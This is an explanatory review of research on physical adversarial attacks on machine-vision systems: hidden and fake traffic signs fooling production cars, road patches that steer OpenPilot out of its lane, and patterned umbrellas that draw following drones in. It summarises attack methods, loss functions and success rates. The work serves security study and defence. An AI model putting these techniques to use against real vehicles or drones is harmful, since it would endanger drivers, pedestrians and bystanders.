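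The researchers chose three hiding attacks: the sticker attack of Eykholt and colleagues, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). These were the only hiding attacks whose inventors had shown, with physical signs, that a pattern could transfer to a model they had no knowledge of. The researchers computed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six patterns for each of two sign types, a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign. They tested one car on both types and the other three on one type each, which made 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern.

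For each combination, the group drove towards the sign three times at 5 mph on a sunny afternoon. If the dashboard displayed the sign, the attack had failed.

Two combinations worked in all three runs and the other 28 never worked, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car. The other four patterns did not, and none of the six hid the speed-limit sign from that car. FTE's inventors had reported success against a commercial system, but Wang and colleagues conclude that this result does not generalise.

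Part of the gap between 51.6% and 6.67% comes from different counting methods. Papers on hiding attacks usually report the share of frames in which a research model misses the sign, while the tests on cars counted whole approaches. A car that detects the sign in a third of the frames will probably display it, and a pattern that would score 67% when counted per frame then scores zero when counted per approach.

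With only three runs per combination, any single zero in the results is weak evidence, because a pattern that works 63% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing three times in a row (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The 84 failed runs together are much stronger evidence. A few of the 28 combinations might sometimes work, but it is very unlikely that most of them often do.

People who think researchers have overstated the threat can fairly cite this result. Someone who sticks one of these printed patterns on a sign, without knowing which cars will pass, would rarely hide the sign from any of them, even though the group picked the attacks most likely to transfer.

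But an attacker targeting a particular model of car may do better than the average by buying or renting one, trying all six patterns in an empty car park and keeping one that works. For one of the four cars, they would have found a pattern that kept the sign off the dashboard in every run. McAfee's researchers found their strip of tape by similar trial and error. Wang and colleagues estimate that the systems they tested account for at least a third of the commercial sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The vulnerable car's share is not public, but a weakness in one popular model could affect many vehicles.

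In the vulnerable car, an icon did not appear on the display. "System" in this study means the sign-recognition system, and the group did not measure whether a car failed to brake. The driver could still see a stop sign with stickers on it and, with driver assistance, is supposed to stop. The danger is greater if drivers rely on the display or if the car brakes for stop signs by itself, though McAfee wrote in 2020 that cars did not yet do the latter.

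### Signs that stay in memory

While investigating why the attacks did so badly, Wang and colleagues found a design feature that research on sign attacks had overlooked. They showed a car a stop sign for one second, hid it and waited 60 seconds. The car stored the sign's type and position until it had driven past that position. They call this spatial memorization and found it in three of the four cars.

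The tracker in the simulated car described earlier has a much shorter memory, dropping a sign after six missed frames, or 0.3 seconds at 20 frames per second. A car with spatial memory remembers a sign however many times it later fails to detect it. Makers may build cars this way because a lorry can block the view of a sign, and a stop sign leaves the camera's view before the car reaches the line.

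A car that remembers the signs it has detected is harder to fool with a hiding attack and easier to fool with an appearing attack. Suppose a car approaches a sign in two equal stretches, and an attack fails completely in the first and works completely in the second, giving it a model-level success rate of 50%. A hiding attack would fail, because the car detects the sign in the first stretch and remembers it. An appearing attack would succeed, because the car detects the false sign in the second stretch and remembers that.

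To extend this to a whole approach, let d be the distance over which the car could detect the sign, v its speed, and t the shortest time in which it can detect a sign and store it. The car covers v·t metres in that time, so the approach contains

m = d / (v·t)

stretches in which it could store the sign. Let fᵢ be the attack's success rate in stretch i. A hiding attack has to work in every stretch, while an appearing attack has to work in at least one:

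hiding success = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing success = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ).

If an attack has a 50% success rate in each of five stretches, hiding a sign succeeds in 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, of approaches, because the attack must work in every stretch. Making a sign appear succeeds in 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%, because the attack has to work in only one. The older measure gives 50% for both.

These formulas treat the stretches as independent, which they probably aren't. A pattern that works at 20 metres on a given afternoon is more likely to work at 15 metres too. In the extreme case, where a pattern either works all the way or fails all the way, both success rates are 50% again. A real car probably falls between these two cases. Even without independence, hiding is always at least as hard as appearing if the two attacks have the same success rates along the road, because a hiding attack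 succeeds at most as often as it does in its worst stretch, and an appearing attack succeeds at least as often as it does in its best.

The cars were tested at 5 mph, but the formulas can also be used to estimate the effect of higher speeds. Suppose that a car needs half a second to store a sign and could detect it from 30 metres. At 5 mph it covers about 1.1 metres in half a second, so the approach contains about 27 half-second intervals. At 35 mph it contains about four. A pattern that hides the sign with a probability of 90% in each interval would then succeed in 0.9²⁷, or about 6%, of approaches at 5 mph, and in 0.9⁴, or about 66%, at 35 mph. The half second is an assumption, and motion blur might weaken the pattern at higher speeds. Still, 6.67% may underestimate how often the attacks would succeed in ordinary traffic.

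Poor transfer, rather than spatial memory, is the simplest explanation for most of the 28 failed attacks. The patterns suited YOLO v5 or Faster R-CNN, and the production cars presumably use different networks. The one car without spatial memory still resisted every pattern it faced. The one car that was fooled had spatial memory, so two of the patterns must have hidden the stop sign from it throughout the approach.

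### Published results, recalculated

Wang and colleagues applied the formulas to earlier attacks on research models. For white-box hiding attacks, the success rate fell from 56.8% at the model level to 6.6%. For hiding attacks that have to transfer, the result was about 13%, which is much closer to the rate they measured with real cars than the original papers' average is.

The new measure also changes how attacks compare. When a paper proposes both a hiding attack and an appearing attack, the older measure can rank the hiding attack as easier, although it is much harder against a car with spatial memory. The group also found that some design improvements that seemed to add more than 20 percentage points to an attack's success by the older measure added only about one at the system level.

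### Patterns designed for the whole vehicle

Failing to display a sign's icon is different from failing to stop, which the same group had earlier studied in simulation. *On the System-Level Effectiveness of Physical Object-Hiding Adversarial Attack in Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reported first results for two published hiding attacks, neither of which affected a driving system's behaviour in a closed loop. The larger 2023 study, described in the opening section, confirmed this for the published attacks, but the group's redesigned attacks, which corrected mistakes in the earlier designs, did affect the system's behaviour.

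Part of the mistake concerned the size of the sign in the image. A search for a pattern tries it at many sizes, and earlier attackers had drawn these sizes uniformly from a range, so that every size was equally likely. A car on the road records mostly small signs. As in the earlier example of pixels and cells, a sign of width L at distance D is s = L·f/D pixels wide, where f is the focal length. At a constant speed v, with η frames per second, the number of frames the camera has taken since distance D₀ is

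F = (D₀ − L·f/s) · η/v.

The derivative of F with respect to s gives the number of frames at each size:

dF/ds = η·L·f / (v·s²).

A sign that looks twice as large therefore appears in a quarter as many frames. When the search samples sizes uniformly between 30 and 416 pixels, 82% of the sampled signs are wider than 100 pixels. By the formula, only about 25% of frames contain a sign that large.

For the other part, which concerned braking, Wang and colleagues limited their search for a sticker pattern to distances at which the car could still stop in time and the detector would find a clean sign. A narrower range also makes it easier to find a pattern that works. In one simulated comparison, a pattern computed for signs 30 to 100 pixels in size hid the sign in 68.3% of frames between 10 and 15 metres, while one computed for 30 to 416 pixels hid it in none of those frames.

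Neither change was enough alone. Correcting the sizes raised the average violation rate from zero to 20%, and restricting the range raised it to 28%. The table gives the rates with both changes, each from ten runs. The original attacks caused no violations in any of these cases.

| Attack and detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers, YOLO v2 | 100% | not compared | not compared |
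| FTE, YOLO v3 | 40% | 100% | not compared |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

There are gaps because the group compared only cases in which the simulated car always stopped for a clean sign. For the 10% entry, they had to add a penalty on total variation, the measure of fine detail described in the previous section.

The attacks worked better at higher speeds because a faster car has to start braking further from the sign, where it looks smaller and is easier to hide. With the hardest braking in the study, 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 20 metres to stop from 35 mph and about 10 metres from 25 mph. The redesigned FTE pattern hid the sign from YOLO v5 in more than 93% of frames beyond 20 metres, but in only 4.3% at 10 to 15 metres.

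The finding that the original attacks were harmless also depends on how hard the car brakes. When Wang and colleagues reduced the deceleration to 3.4 metres per second squared, which they treat as safe braking, the original FTE attack caused violations at 35 mph in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. With hard braking, it caused none. At the gentler rate the car needs 36 metres to stop, but the original pattern hid the sign in every frame beyond 35 metres. A real car that detected a sign late would presumably brake as hard as it could, so the gentler figures may exaggerate the danger. However, the result of no violations assumes braking that passengers may find uncomfortable.

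This simulated car had no spatial memory, so it's natural to ask whether the redesigned patterns would survive in a car that has it. The hiding formula gives a rough answer if each 5-metre band in the study counts as one stretch and the product stops at the braking distance, since a sign that the car stores any later comes too late. For FTE on YOLO v5 at 35 mph, with hard braking, the bands from 20 to 45 metres give:

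- original pattern: 0.118 × 0.516 × 0.961 × 1 × 1 ≈ 6%;
- redesigned pattern: 0.934 × 0.997 × 1 × 1 × 1 ≈ 93%.

By this estimate, spatial memory protects the car well against patterns designed without considering braking, but hardly at all against patterns designed to account for it. The estimate relies on the study's generous assumptions about the attacker, including knowledge of the detector's weights, and the group tested the driving only in simulation. They left commercial systems to future work. Their later tests on cars used the published attacks, with patterns computed on research models, so the low success rate in those tests is not evidence that a redesigned attack would fail.

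### Pictures that a car reads as signs

If spatial memory favours appearing attacks, which make a car detect a sign where there is none, then these are the more worrying kind. An attacker doesn't need to touch a real sign and can put the adversarial object on a billboard or the back of a van. A false stop sign or 5 km/h limit could make a car brake in fast traffic.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), two of whom had also worked on the tests of the four cars, made such objects with a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from written descriptions, in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Their method, DiffSign, is meant to produce a picture that looks like a logo or graffiti to people but that a detector identifies as a sign.

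The description keeps some features of the real sign, such as its shape, and replaces those by which people recognise it. In one example, a painted ghost takes the place of the word "STOP". The search then makes this sum as small as possible:

Lₛ + λ·L_d.

L_d is large while the detector's confidence in the false sign is below its threshold, and falls to zero once the confidence reaches that threshold. Lₛ measures how poorly the picture matches the replacement features in the description, using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text. This term keeps the real sign's lettering from reappearing. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms.

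The search adjusts the text-to-image model's starting input, such as its initial random noise, rather than the pixels of the finished picture. Each candidate is therefore an image the model would generate, with objects and textures instead of the speckle of earlier attacks. The group also places each candidate in photographs of real scenes and distorts it to imitate other viewing angles, much as in the sticker attacks.

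Ma and colleagues printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres wide and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, with a camera configured like those in Apollo, Baidu's driving system. The table gives the share of frames in which YOLO v5, the surrogate model, detected the false sign.

| False sign | Sunny | Cloudy | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
| 5 km/h limit | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

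The overall average was 83.3%. Even at the lowest figure, 47.8%, the appearing formula gives a 96% chance of fooling a car with spatial memory over five independent stretches.

The pictures also transferred well to other detectors, six of which reported the false stop sign in 64% to 100% of frames on a sunny day. In a separate digital test on eight detectors, DiffSign averaged 82.7%. An older appearing attack from the SIB paper, which works on individual pixels, scored 98.6% on its surrogate, YOLO v3, but only 0.9% on YOLO v4 and 17.0% on average. Poor transfer also seems to be why most of the hiding patterns failed on production cars, and DiffSign largely avoids it.

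Using the detector to guide the search contributes a lot to DiffSign's results, as a comparison with an earlier method, NDD, indicates. NDD also draws pictures from a description, but does not use the detector to guide the drawing. With the same description, its pictures scored 15.3% without the word "STOP" and 45.8% with it, still well below DiffSign. The comparison does not fully rule out that a red octagon with a ghost on it is simply a bad copy of a stop sign, which any detector would be likely to report as one. The shape and colour of the real sign may well be necessary too.

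Ma and colleagues also tried the posters on two commercial sign-recognition systems, from two leading car brands, and report a success rate of 97% across two types of sign and several positions. The attacker needed no knowledge of the cars' recognition models. This rate is hard to compare with the 6.67% for hiding attacks, because both the task and the method of making the patterns had changed, but the difference is in the direction the formulas predict. The test covered only two systems, and the group that ran it had designed the attack.

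The 97% figure measures only what the cars recognised. The group tested the effect on driving in a simulator, where DiffSign caused an unneeded emergency stop in every run and the older attacks caused none. A production car that only displays the sign would not brake, and one that checks the limit against a map might ignore a sudden 5 km/h limit on a motorway.

An attacker could get the same result more crudely by putting up a copy of a real stop sign. A car would probably detect the copy at least as reliably as a DiffSign poster of a ghost, and its spatial memory would keep it just as long. DiffSign adds disguise, since a passer-by might report a counterfeit sign but ignore a strange advertisement. Ma and colleagues also argue that a poster resembling ordinary street art breaks no traffic rules. Disguise matters more to an attacker who wants the object to stay up for weeks than to one who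 needs it for a single evening.

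## Patches on the road and automatic lane keeping

Some cars only display the signs they read, but a car with automatic lane centring steers by the lane lines it detects. An error in detecting those lines turns the wheels almost at once. Spatial memory, which lets some cars remember a stop sign after reading it once, does not help with lane errors because the car has to find the lane again in every image.

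### From lane lines to steering

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes how lane keeping works in OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software that owners can add to more than 80 car models by mounting a dashcam. Twenty times a second, a neural network takes an image of the road ahead and predicts points at one-metre intervals along the left lane line, the right lane line and the likely driving path. The software fits a smooth curve to each set of points and averages the three curves, weighting each by the network's confidence in it. This average is the desired path, and a controller computes the steering angle needed to follow it.

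The network also receives some of its own internal values from the previous image, because lane lines seldom change much in a twentieth of a second. This steadies its output against a brief error but probably does little against many misleading images in a row.

A limit on how fast the steering angle can change gives more protection. OpenPilot can change the angle by at most 0.25° every 10 milliseconds, or 1.25° per image. At 45 mph, an attack that works on a single image moves the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres, so the attacker has to fool the network in many images in a row.

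If the attack keeps working, the drift builds up quickly. Suppose the car is driving straight and the software begins to steer left at the highest rate it allows. For small angles, the sideways distance after time t is roughly

y = v²·r·t³ / (6·L),

where v is the speed, L the distance between the axles, and r the rate at which the front wheels turn, in radians per second. Take a car with axles 2.7 metres apart whose front wheels turn 1° for every 15° at the steering wheel. At 65 mph it has moved about 10 centimetres after 0.4 seconds and 77 centimetres after 0.8. The Toyota RAV4 that Sato and colleagues use as their reference touches the line of a standard American highway lane after 73.5 centimetres. The steering limit therefore delays the car's departure from the lane by less than a second, and for the first half of that time a driver would see very little happen.

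### Three stickers and a Tesla

Sato and colleagues knew of only one earlier attack on a production lane-centring system, by a security group at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) covers several attacks on Tesla's driver-assistance system. According to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*, the group at first judged the car's lane recognition to be robust, presumably because Tesla had trained it on broken and partly covered lines. The group then put three small stickers on the road, and the car detected a lane that wasn't there and steered into the oncoming lane.

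The same ability that lets a network complete a lane from worn markings may also lead it to complete one from a few stickers. As with traffic signs, it seems to have been easier to make something appear than to hide it.

The attack required access only to the road, but the research behind it required access to the car's Autopilot computer. The abstract quoted by Schneier in *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot* states that the group had root access, meaning full control. The group also used this access to take over the steering remotely, and some news reports confused that attack with the one using stickers.

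A Tesla spokesperson said that the company had fixed the remote-steering flaw but called the sticker attack unrealistic, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic*. Tesla argued that a driver can take over at any time and should always be ready to.

Sato and colleagues raise a different objection. The stickers were on a stretch of road without lane lines, but lane centring is designed for roads that have them. They wanted to know whether an attack could work where the real lines were clearly visible.

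### A patch that looks like road dirt

The attacker puts a large printed patch on the road, coloured like asphalt and covered with pale marks that resemble dirt. The attacker knows everything about the lane-centring software, which is easy for OpenPilot because its code is public, and has one recording of a drive along the target road.

To keep the pattern inconspicuous, the group let it only lighten the asphalt, using shades of grey darker than the lane lines. In the main tests, marks could cover at most half of the patch. Where the patch covered a real lane line, the group redrew the line in its original place so that a person would still see the correct lane.

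In earlier sections, the attacker's problem was to find a surface p that works for most viewing conditions s, which the attacker does not control. Here the pattern itself changes s. If the patch makes the car steer left, the next image shows the road from further left and at a slightly different angle. Each view depends on the error before it:

xₜ = R(p, sₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = M(sₜ, aₜ),

where aₜ is the steering angle that the software computes from xₜ, together with what it retains from earlier images. M is a motion model, a set of equations that give the car's next position and heading. Sato and colleagues used a standard one that treats the car as a bicycle and needs only its speed and a few dimensions from the specifications.

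The researchers could not drive a real car for each of the thousands of steps in the search, so they altered images from a recorded drive instead. They converted each image to a view from above, inserted the patch, and shifted and turned the image to match how the car would have drifted. They then converted it back to the camera's view. This leaves gaps at the edges of the image, but the network uses only the central part.

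The search also needed a new loss, because an attack on lane detection has to change the shape of a curve rather than lower a probability, as attacks on sign detectors do. The group couldn't optimise the steering angle directly because the controller's calculations don't provide a usable gradient. They instead maximised the slope of the desired path towards one side, summed over all points and images, with a penalty for bright marks. The controller follows this path, so bending it makes the vehicle steer to that side.

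### How often it works

Sato and colleagues tested the method on 40 ten-second clips of real driving in California, half on highways and half on local roads. For each clip, they computed one patch to send the car left and another to send it right, for 80 cases in total. An attack counted as successful if the car reached the lane line within 2.5 seconds. The attack succeeded in 97.5% to 100% of cases, depending on how faint the marks had to be, and successful attacks took about 0.9 seconds on average. An early version of the work, *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (2020), had reported 1.3 seconds at the fastest.

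By the formula above, a car steering as fast as the limit allows would take about 0.8 seconds to leave its lane on a highway. The patches therefore made cars leave the lane almost as fast as the software permits.

A comparison with two simpler attacks shows how much the motion model contributes. The first used the same loss but computed the pattern from random shifts and angles around a single image, which is expectation over transformation without the car's own movement. The second was a solid white line painted across the same area, in the most effective position tried. The table gives success rates for patches of three lengths.

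| Attack | 12 m | 18 m | 36 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch computed with the motion model | 66.3% | 82.5% | 100% |
| Patch computed from random views | 0% | 8.8% | 50.0% |
| Painted white line | 2.5% | 13.8% | 53.8% |

The stickers in front of the Tesla covered less than 5 metres, so on a road with visible lane lines they would probably have done very little, at least to OpenPilot. An attacker needs a much larger patch to override real lines. The patches in the main tests were 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long, and putting something that size on a road in use is far harder than putting a sticker on a sign. Sato and colleagues found that covering about half the area still gave a 93.8% success rate, but even that would take a lot of work.

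The 80 cases also favour the attacker. Each patch suited one stretch of road and one direction, and the group tested it with the same image-shifting method they had used to compute it. They partly addressed this by adding random errors to the car's position. The success rate was still 95% when the car was on average a metre away from the position used in the search.

This attack also works better when the attacker knows the model. The method worked on three versions of OpenPilot's lane detector when the group computed patches for each, but a patch computed for one version worked on another only 63% of the time. The group had no access to the lane-detection models of Tesla or General Motors, so the results don't show how those companies' cars would react.

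### Three further tests

The group ran three more tests, each of which made a different part of the attack real.

| Test | The patch | The car's movement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper road at 1:12 scale | Printed on paper | None, as the camera stood on a tripod | Steering of 24.5° to the left, against 0.9° to the right without the patch |
| Driving simulator | Part of the virtual road | Simulated, in a closed loop | A crash in every run |
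| 2019 Toyota Camry at 28 mph | None, as the group fed false lane lines into the software | Real | The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in 10 of 10 runs |

Only the paper road test used a printed pattern and a real camera. The steering angle differed by about 5% from the one computed in advance and stayed above 20° under 12 lighting conditions. The brightest was 1,210 lux, which corresponds to an overcast midday. The test did not include direct sunlight, which is roughly a hundred times brighter.

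In the simulator, a 70-metre patch made the car hit a concrete barrier beside a highway after an average of 0.97 seconds and an oncoming truck on a local road after 1.36 seconds. Without the patch, the car never strayed more than about 2 centimetres.

The Camry test measured what happens once the lane lines are wrong. The false lines came from a simulator run at the same speed, so images from the car's own camera did not affect the steering. No real car drove over a printed patch in any test. Sato and colleagues attribute this to safety and their lack of a private test track, and acknowledge the gap between their results and a real attack. The evidence for each step is good, but errors could still add up across the steps, for instance if vibration and glare weakened the pattern just enough that the system followed the real lane lines.

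### Can the driver take over in time?

Tesla's reply to Keen Lab applies to every lane-centring system that a driver has to supervise, but how good it is depends largely on whether the driver can react in time. Sato and colleagues use a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, from the California Department of Motor Vehicles' handbook for commercial drivers. This allows 1.75 seconds to see and recognise a hazard and at least 0.75 seconds to act. British guidance and the US National Safety Council use 3 seconds.

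At 65 mph, a car that reaches the lane line 0.9 seconds after it starts to drift has travelled about 26 metres. If the driver starts to react when the drift begins and takes 2.5 seconds to act, the car travels about 73 metres before the driver does anything, about 47 of them after reaching the line.

A driver who noticed the patch from further back could react sooner. To find out how likely this is, the group showed 100 people pictures from the driver's seat and asked whether they would take over. For the view 2.5 seconds before the car left its lane, fewer than 20% said they would, even with the most visible pattern. With the two fainter patterns, the share was below 15%, about the same as for a plain patch. The survey was online and used still pictures, and the group excluded anyone who would have taken over on the unaltered road. But the result is plausible, since drivers have no reason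 to think that a dirty patch of asphalt is dangerous.

The 2.5-second reaction time may be too long for attentive drivers. It describes braking for a hazard, and someone with both hands on the wheel might feel it turn and resist within a fraction of that time. The group argues that steering becomes like braking once the software is in control, because the driver is no longer actively steering. They add that drivers who rely on automation are often even slower, and cite a simulator study in which 40% failed to prevent a crash 6.2 seconds after Autopilot stopped working. Neither point establishes how quickly a driver with a firm grip would respond to this fault, which the experiments did not measure.

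A car can also touch a lane line without crashing. On a wide highway with an empty lane alongside, a driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds may still have room to steer back. A driver on a narrow road with oncoming traffic does not have that room, since the simulated car hit the truck after drifting only 55 centimetres. Supervision is therefore a reasonable safeguard where there is room to recover, but a poor one beside a barrier or an oncoming lane.

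The Camry's other safety features did not prevent the collisions. Its lane-departure warning never sounded because it relied on the same false lane lines. The forward-collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and automatic emergency braking never activated. Toyota's manual suggests that the system brakes only when a collision is extremely likely. It may also detect cardboard boxes less easily than cars, so this test is weak evidence about emergency braking in general.

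Sato and colleagues also tried five standard ways of filtering the images, including compression and blurring. At settings that left normal lane keeping intact, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. A detailed map of the lane lines would be a better check because a patch on the road can't change it. The researchers consider this more practical than adding laser sensors to ordinary cars, although someone has to keep the map accurate and the car has to determine its position precisely enough to use it.

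### Newer tests, with and without a lane detector

End-to-end driving systems have no separate lane detector, so an attacker has no detected lane curve to distort. Three studies from 2026 examine such systems or parts of them, though none uses a printed road patch.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* is the closest to a physical test. The researchers drove a small robot vehicle around a track at 1 to 2 metres per second. Its network uses images of the road to pick a point to steer towards. After five seconds of normal driving, a projector cast false lane lines onto the track for eight seconds, making this a physical attack that used light instead of a made object. The steering command differed from its normal average by 0.274 on the robot's own scale, compared with 0.018 without an attack.

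The other attacks in that study were digital. The single-step fast method produced a deviation of 0.272, almost the same as the projected lines. It could change each pixel by up to roughly 57 levels out of 255, about seven times the limit used in most of the pixel-level work described earlier. An iterative attack reached 0.419, but computing it on the robot increased the processing time per image more than thirtyfold and cut the frame rate by 68.5%, so some of the steering error may have come from delays in the control loop. The projected lines needed no computing on the robot. The researchers measured steering commands and did not record whether the robot left its lane.

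In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested two end-to-end driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in a closed-loop simulator. They placed nothing on the road and only altered the camera images digitally. They imitated the blur that sound waves can cause in a stabilised camera and the coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, and they made small pixel changes that add ghost objects.

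Blurring every image had the largest effect on lane keeping. Transfuser's average distance from the lane centre rose from 0.23 to 1.47 metres and Interfuser's from 0.14 to 5.13 metres, and Interfuser completed only 9% of its route before it got stuck. The pixel changes hardly affected either car's lane position, with average distances between 0.10 and 0.38 metres, but in one setting they reduced Transfuser's driving score from 100 to about 1. That score combines distance completed with penalties for collisions and for running red lights and stop signs.

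These results come from a single route of 1,130 metres, and some look like chance. Interfuser scored 100 under several kinds of interference but 74 without an attack, because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. The large effect of constant blur is convincing, but the differences between milder attacks are not. Heavy blur over the whole image is very different from a pattern on one part of the road, so the study is only indirect evidence about patches.

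*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used a full-size car, an Audi Q8, but did not test in a closed loop. Its models predict the car's path from 97 numbers that the rest of the software already extracted, including the car's distance from the lane centre, the curve of the road and the positions of nearby vehicles. The attack was digital and changed each number by at most 0.05, or 5 centimetres for a distance. The predicted paths were off by less than 10 centimetres without an attack, but with an iterative attack the end of the path was off by 5 to 8 metres.

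A path predictor can turn small errors about the lane into large ones, but someone who puts an object on the road cannot choose 97 numbers independently. The predictions also never reached the Audi's steering, so the attack did not affect how the car drove.

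## Patterned umbrellas and drones that follow people

A car drives over a road patch in a second or two, but a drone that follows a person keeps its camera on them for minutes and moves according to what it records. The person therefore has plenty of time to put something misleading in front of the camera. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) used umbrellas printed with patterns that draw the drone towards whoever holds them. The group, at the University of California, Irvine, includes the researchers who led the road-patch study and the tests on four production cars. It presented the work at a security conference in February 2026.

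Many consumer drones can follow a person automatically, a function that makers sell under names such as Active Track. Police forces and border agencies use it too.

### How a drone keeps its distance

The operator draws a box around a person on the screen, and the software stores that part of the image as a template. In each new frame, a neural network called a single-object tracker searches near the person's last position for the best match to the template. It proposes several boxes, each with a confidence score, and the software uses the highest-scoring one.

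The drone turns, climbs or descends to keep this box in the centre of the image. It flies forward when the box becomes smaller than it was at the start and backward when the box becomes larger. Xie and colleagues describe this as the most widely used way of controlling distance. It suits a drone with one camera because a smaller box normally means that the person has moved away. As with the road signs, a person of height s at distance d appears f·s/d pixels tall in an image from a camera of focal length f.

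Suppose the drone starts at distance d₀, and a pattern makes the tracker report a box whose height is only a fraction k of the person's real height in the image. The drone flies forward until the reported box is back to its original height:

k·f·s/d = f·s/d₀, so d = k·d₀.

The distance control works correctly but uses a wrong measurement, so a drone set to follow at 10 metres settles at 10 × k metres, or 6 metres when k = 0.6.

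Because the umbrella covers the person, Xie and colleagues measure the box relative to the umbrella. They calculate k = λ·r, where λ is the umbrella's width divided by the person's height and r is the size of the box as a fraction of the umbrella. For an umbrella 1 metre wide, a person 1.7 metres tall and a box half as high as the umbrella, k is about 0.29, so a drone that started 10 metres away settles at 2.9 metres.

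The formula only works if r is a ratio of lengths, but the paper defines r as a ratio of areas, which exaggerates the effect. A box with half the umbrella's area has about 71% of its height, so the drone in the example would settle at 4.2 metres. The error affects the paper's predictions from video but not the distances the group measured on the ground and in flight.

### Drawing the drone all the way in

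With a constant k, the drone stops at k·d₀ and hovers there. To keep it moving, the pattern has to make the reported box too small at every new distance as well, which means that

k < d/d₀

all the way in. For a drone that started at 10 metres, k must be below 0.6 at 6 metres, below 0.3 at 3 metres and below 0.05 at half a metre. The shrinkage has to grow as the drone approaches.

A pattern that produced a tiny box from the beginning would satisfy the condition, but the camera's resolution makes this difficult. A detail one-twentieth of a person's height is about 8.5 centimetres tall. With the focal length of 1,000 pixels used in earlier examples, it covers 170 pixels at half a metre but only 8 or 9 at 10 metres, which leaves little room for a pattern. An attacker therefore needs coarse features that work from far away and finer ones that work at close range.

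Xie and colleagues find such a pattern by simulating the approach. They start with a video frame of a person pointing an umbrella at the drone and use the umbrella's size to estimate its distance. They then enlarge the image in steps to imitate a camera coming closer, rendering the pattern on a three-dimensional model of the umbrella at each step. For each step, they choose a target box small enough to bring the drone to the next step.

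The search adjusts the pattern to reduce a weighted sum over all the frames and stages. One term measures how far the tracker's proposed boxes are from the target box. Another, −log(score), is large when the tracker has little confidence in a box, and is included because a drone may ignore a box with a low score. The sum also includes total variation, which penalises fine speckle, as in the stop-sign work. Throughout the search, the group randomly varies the umbrella's angle and colours, a technique called expectation over transformation.

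Simulating the drone's approach serves the same purpose as the motion model in the road-patch study, but the drone's path is simpler because it runs roughly straight towards the umbrella.

The staged search produced patterns with a cascade of repeated structures. When the group computed a pattern without the stages, against a tracker called MixFormer, it looked like a small standing person. A tracker that locks on to this figure marks the same fraction of the umbrella at every distance, so the drone flies part of the way to the umbrella and stops.

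### Tests on known trackers

To design these patterns, an attacker needs white-box knowledge of the tracker, which Xie and colleagues expect to come from reverse-engineering a drone. The attacker also needs videos of people being followed, but not videos of the place where the attack will happen.

The group first added the patterns digitally to recorded videos and ran four trackers on them. A frame counted as a success if the tracker reported a small enough box inside the umbrella with enough confidence, and the group averaged the results over many thresholds for box size and confidence. Staged patterns scored 53.6% on average and patterns without stages 33.9%. These scores are useful for comparing patterns but do not measure the share of drones that an attacker would draw in.

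An umbrella printed with a photograph of the target scored 36.0% in a familiar setting. A person with no knowledge of machine learning could therefore do about as well there as someone with an unstaged pattern. When both the person and the place were new, the photograph scored 12.6%, compared with 34.0% for the staged patterns.

For the physical test, the group printed umbrellas and built a drone with its own camera and tracking software. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it, and stopped when the box reported by the software had returned to its original size. The group repeated this from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres. The table gives the share of trials that ended within each distance.

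| Pattern | 9 m | 6 m | 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged, two trackers | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without stages, four trackers | 100% | 85.7% to 100% | 0% |

The group chose 9 metres as the range of a net gun, 6 metres as the range of a known attack that projects light into a drone's cameras, and half a metre as arm's length. The 9-metre column means little, because some trials began closer than that. The half-metre column is much more informative, because k has to fall to about 0.04 to bring a drone that starts 12 metres away within arm's length, and only the staged patterns achieved this.

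The test was closed-loop, since the images came from a real camera and each depended on the drone's last position. But a person moved the drone by walking, so the test left out wind, overshoot and any obstacle avoidance. The group also used the same person and place as in the videos from which it had computed the patterns, which made the task easier.

### Three drones on sale

Xie and colleagues flew three commercial drones ten times each, without knowing anything about the drones' tracking models. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres from the umbrella, while the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1 follow at about 2 metres by default. The table gives the share of flights that ended within each distance.

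| Final distance | DJI Mini 4 Pro | DJI Neo | HoverAir X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 m or less | 60% | started closer | started closer |
| 6 m or less | 30% | started closer | started closer |
| 0.5 m or less | 0% | 60% | 80% |

The group counts the last row as crashes, although the criterion is distance. In one demonstration, the person holding the umbrella used it to hit the HoverAir. In another, they caught the Mini 4 Pro with a net gun. A recording of the Mini 4 Pro's controller shows the tracking box shrinking to a small part of the umbrella, and then the drone flying forward at 5 metres per second and descending at 2.5. This is good evidence for the group's explanation of why the drone moved.

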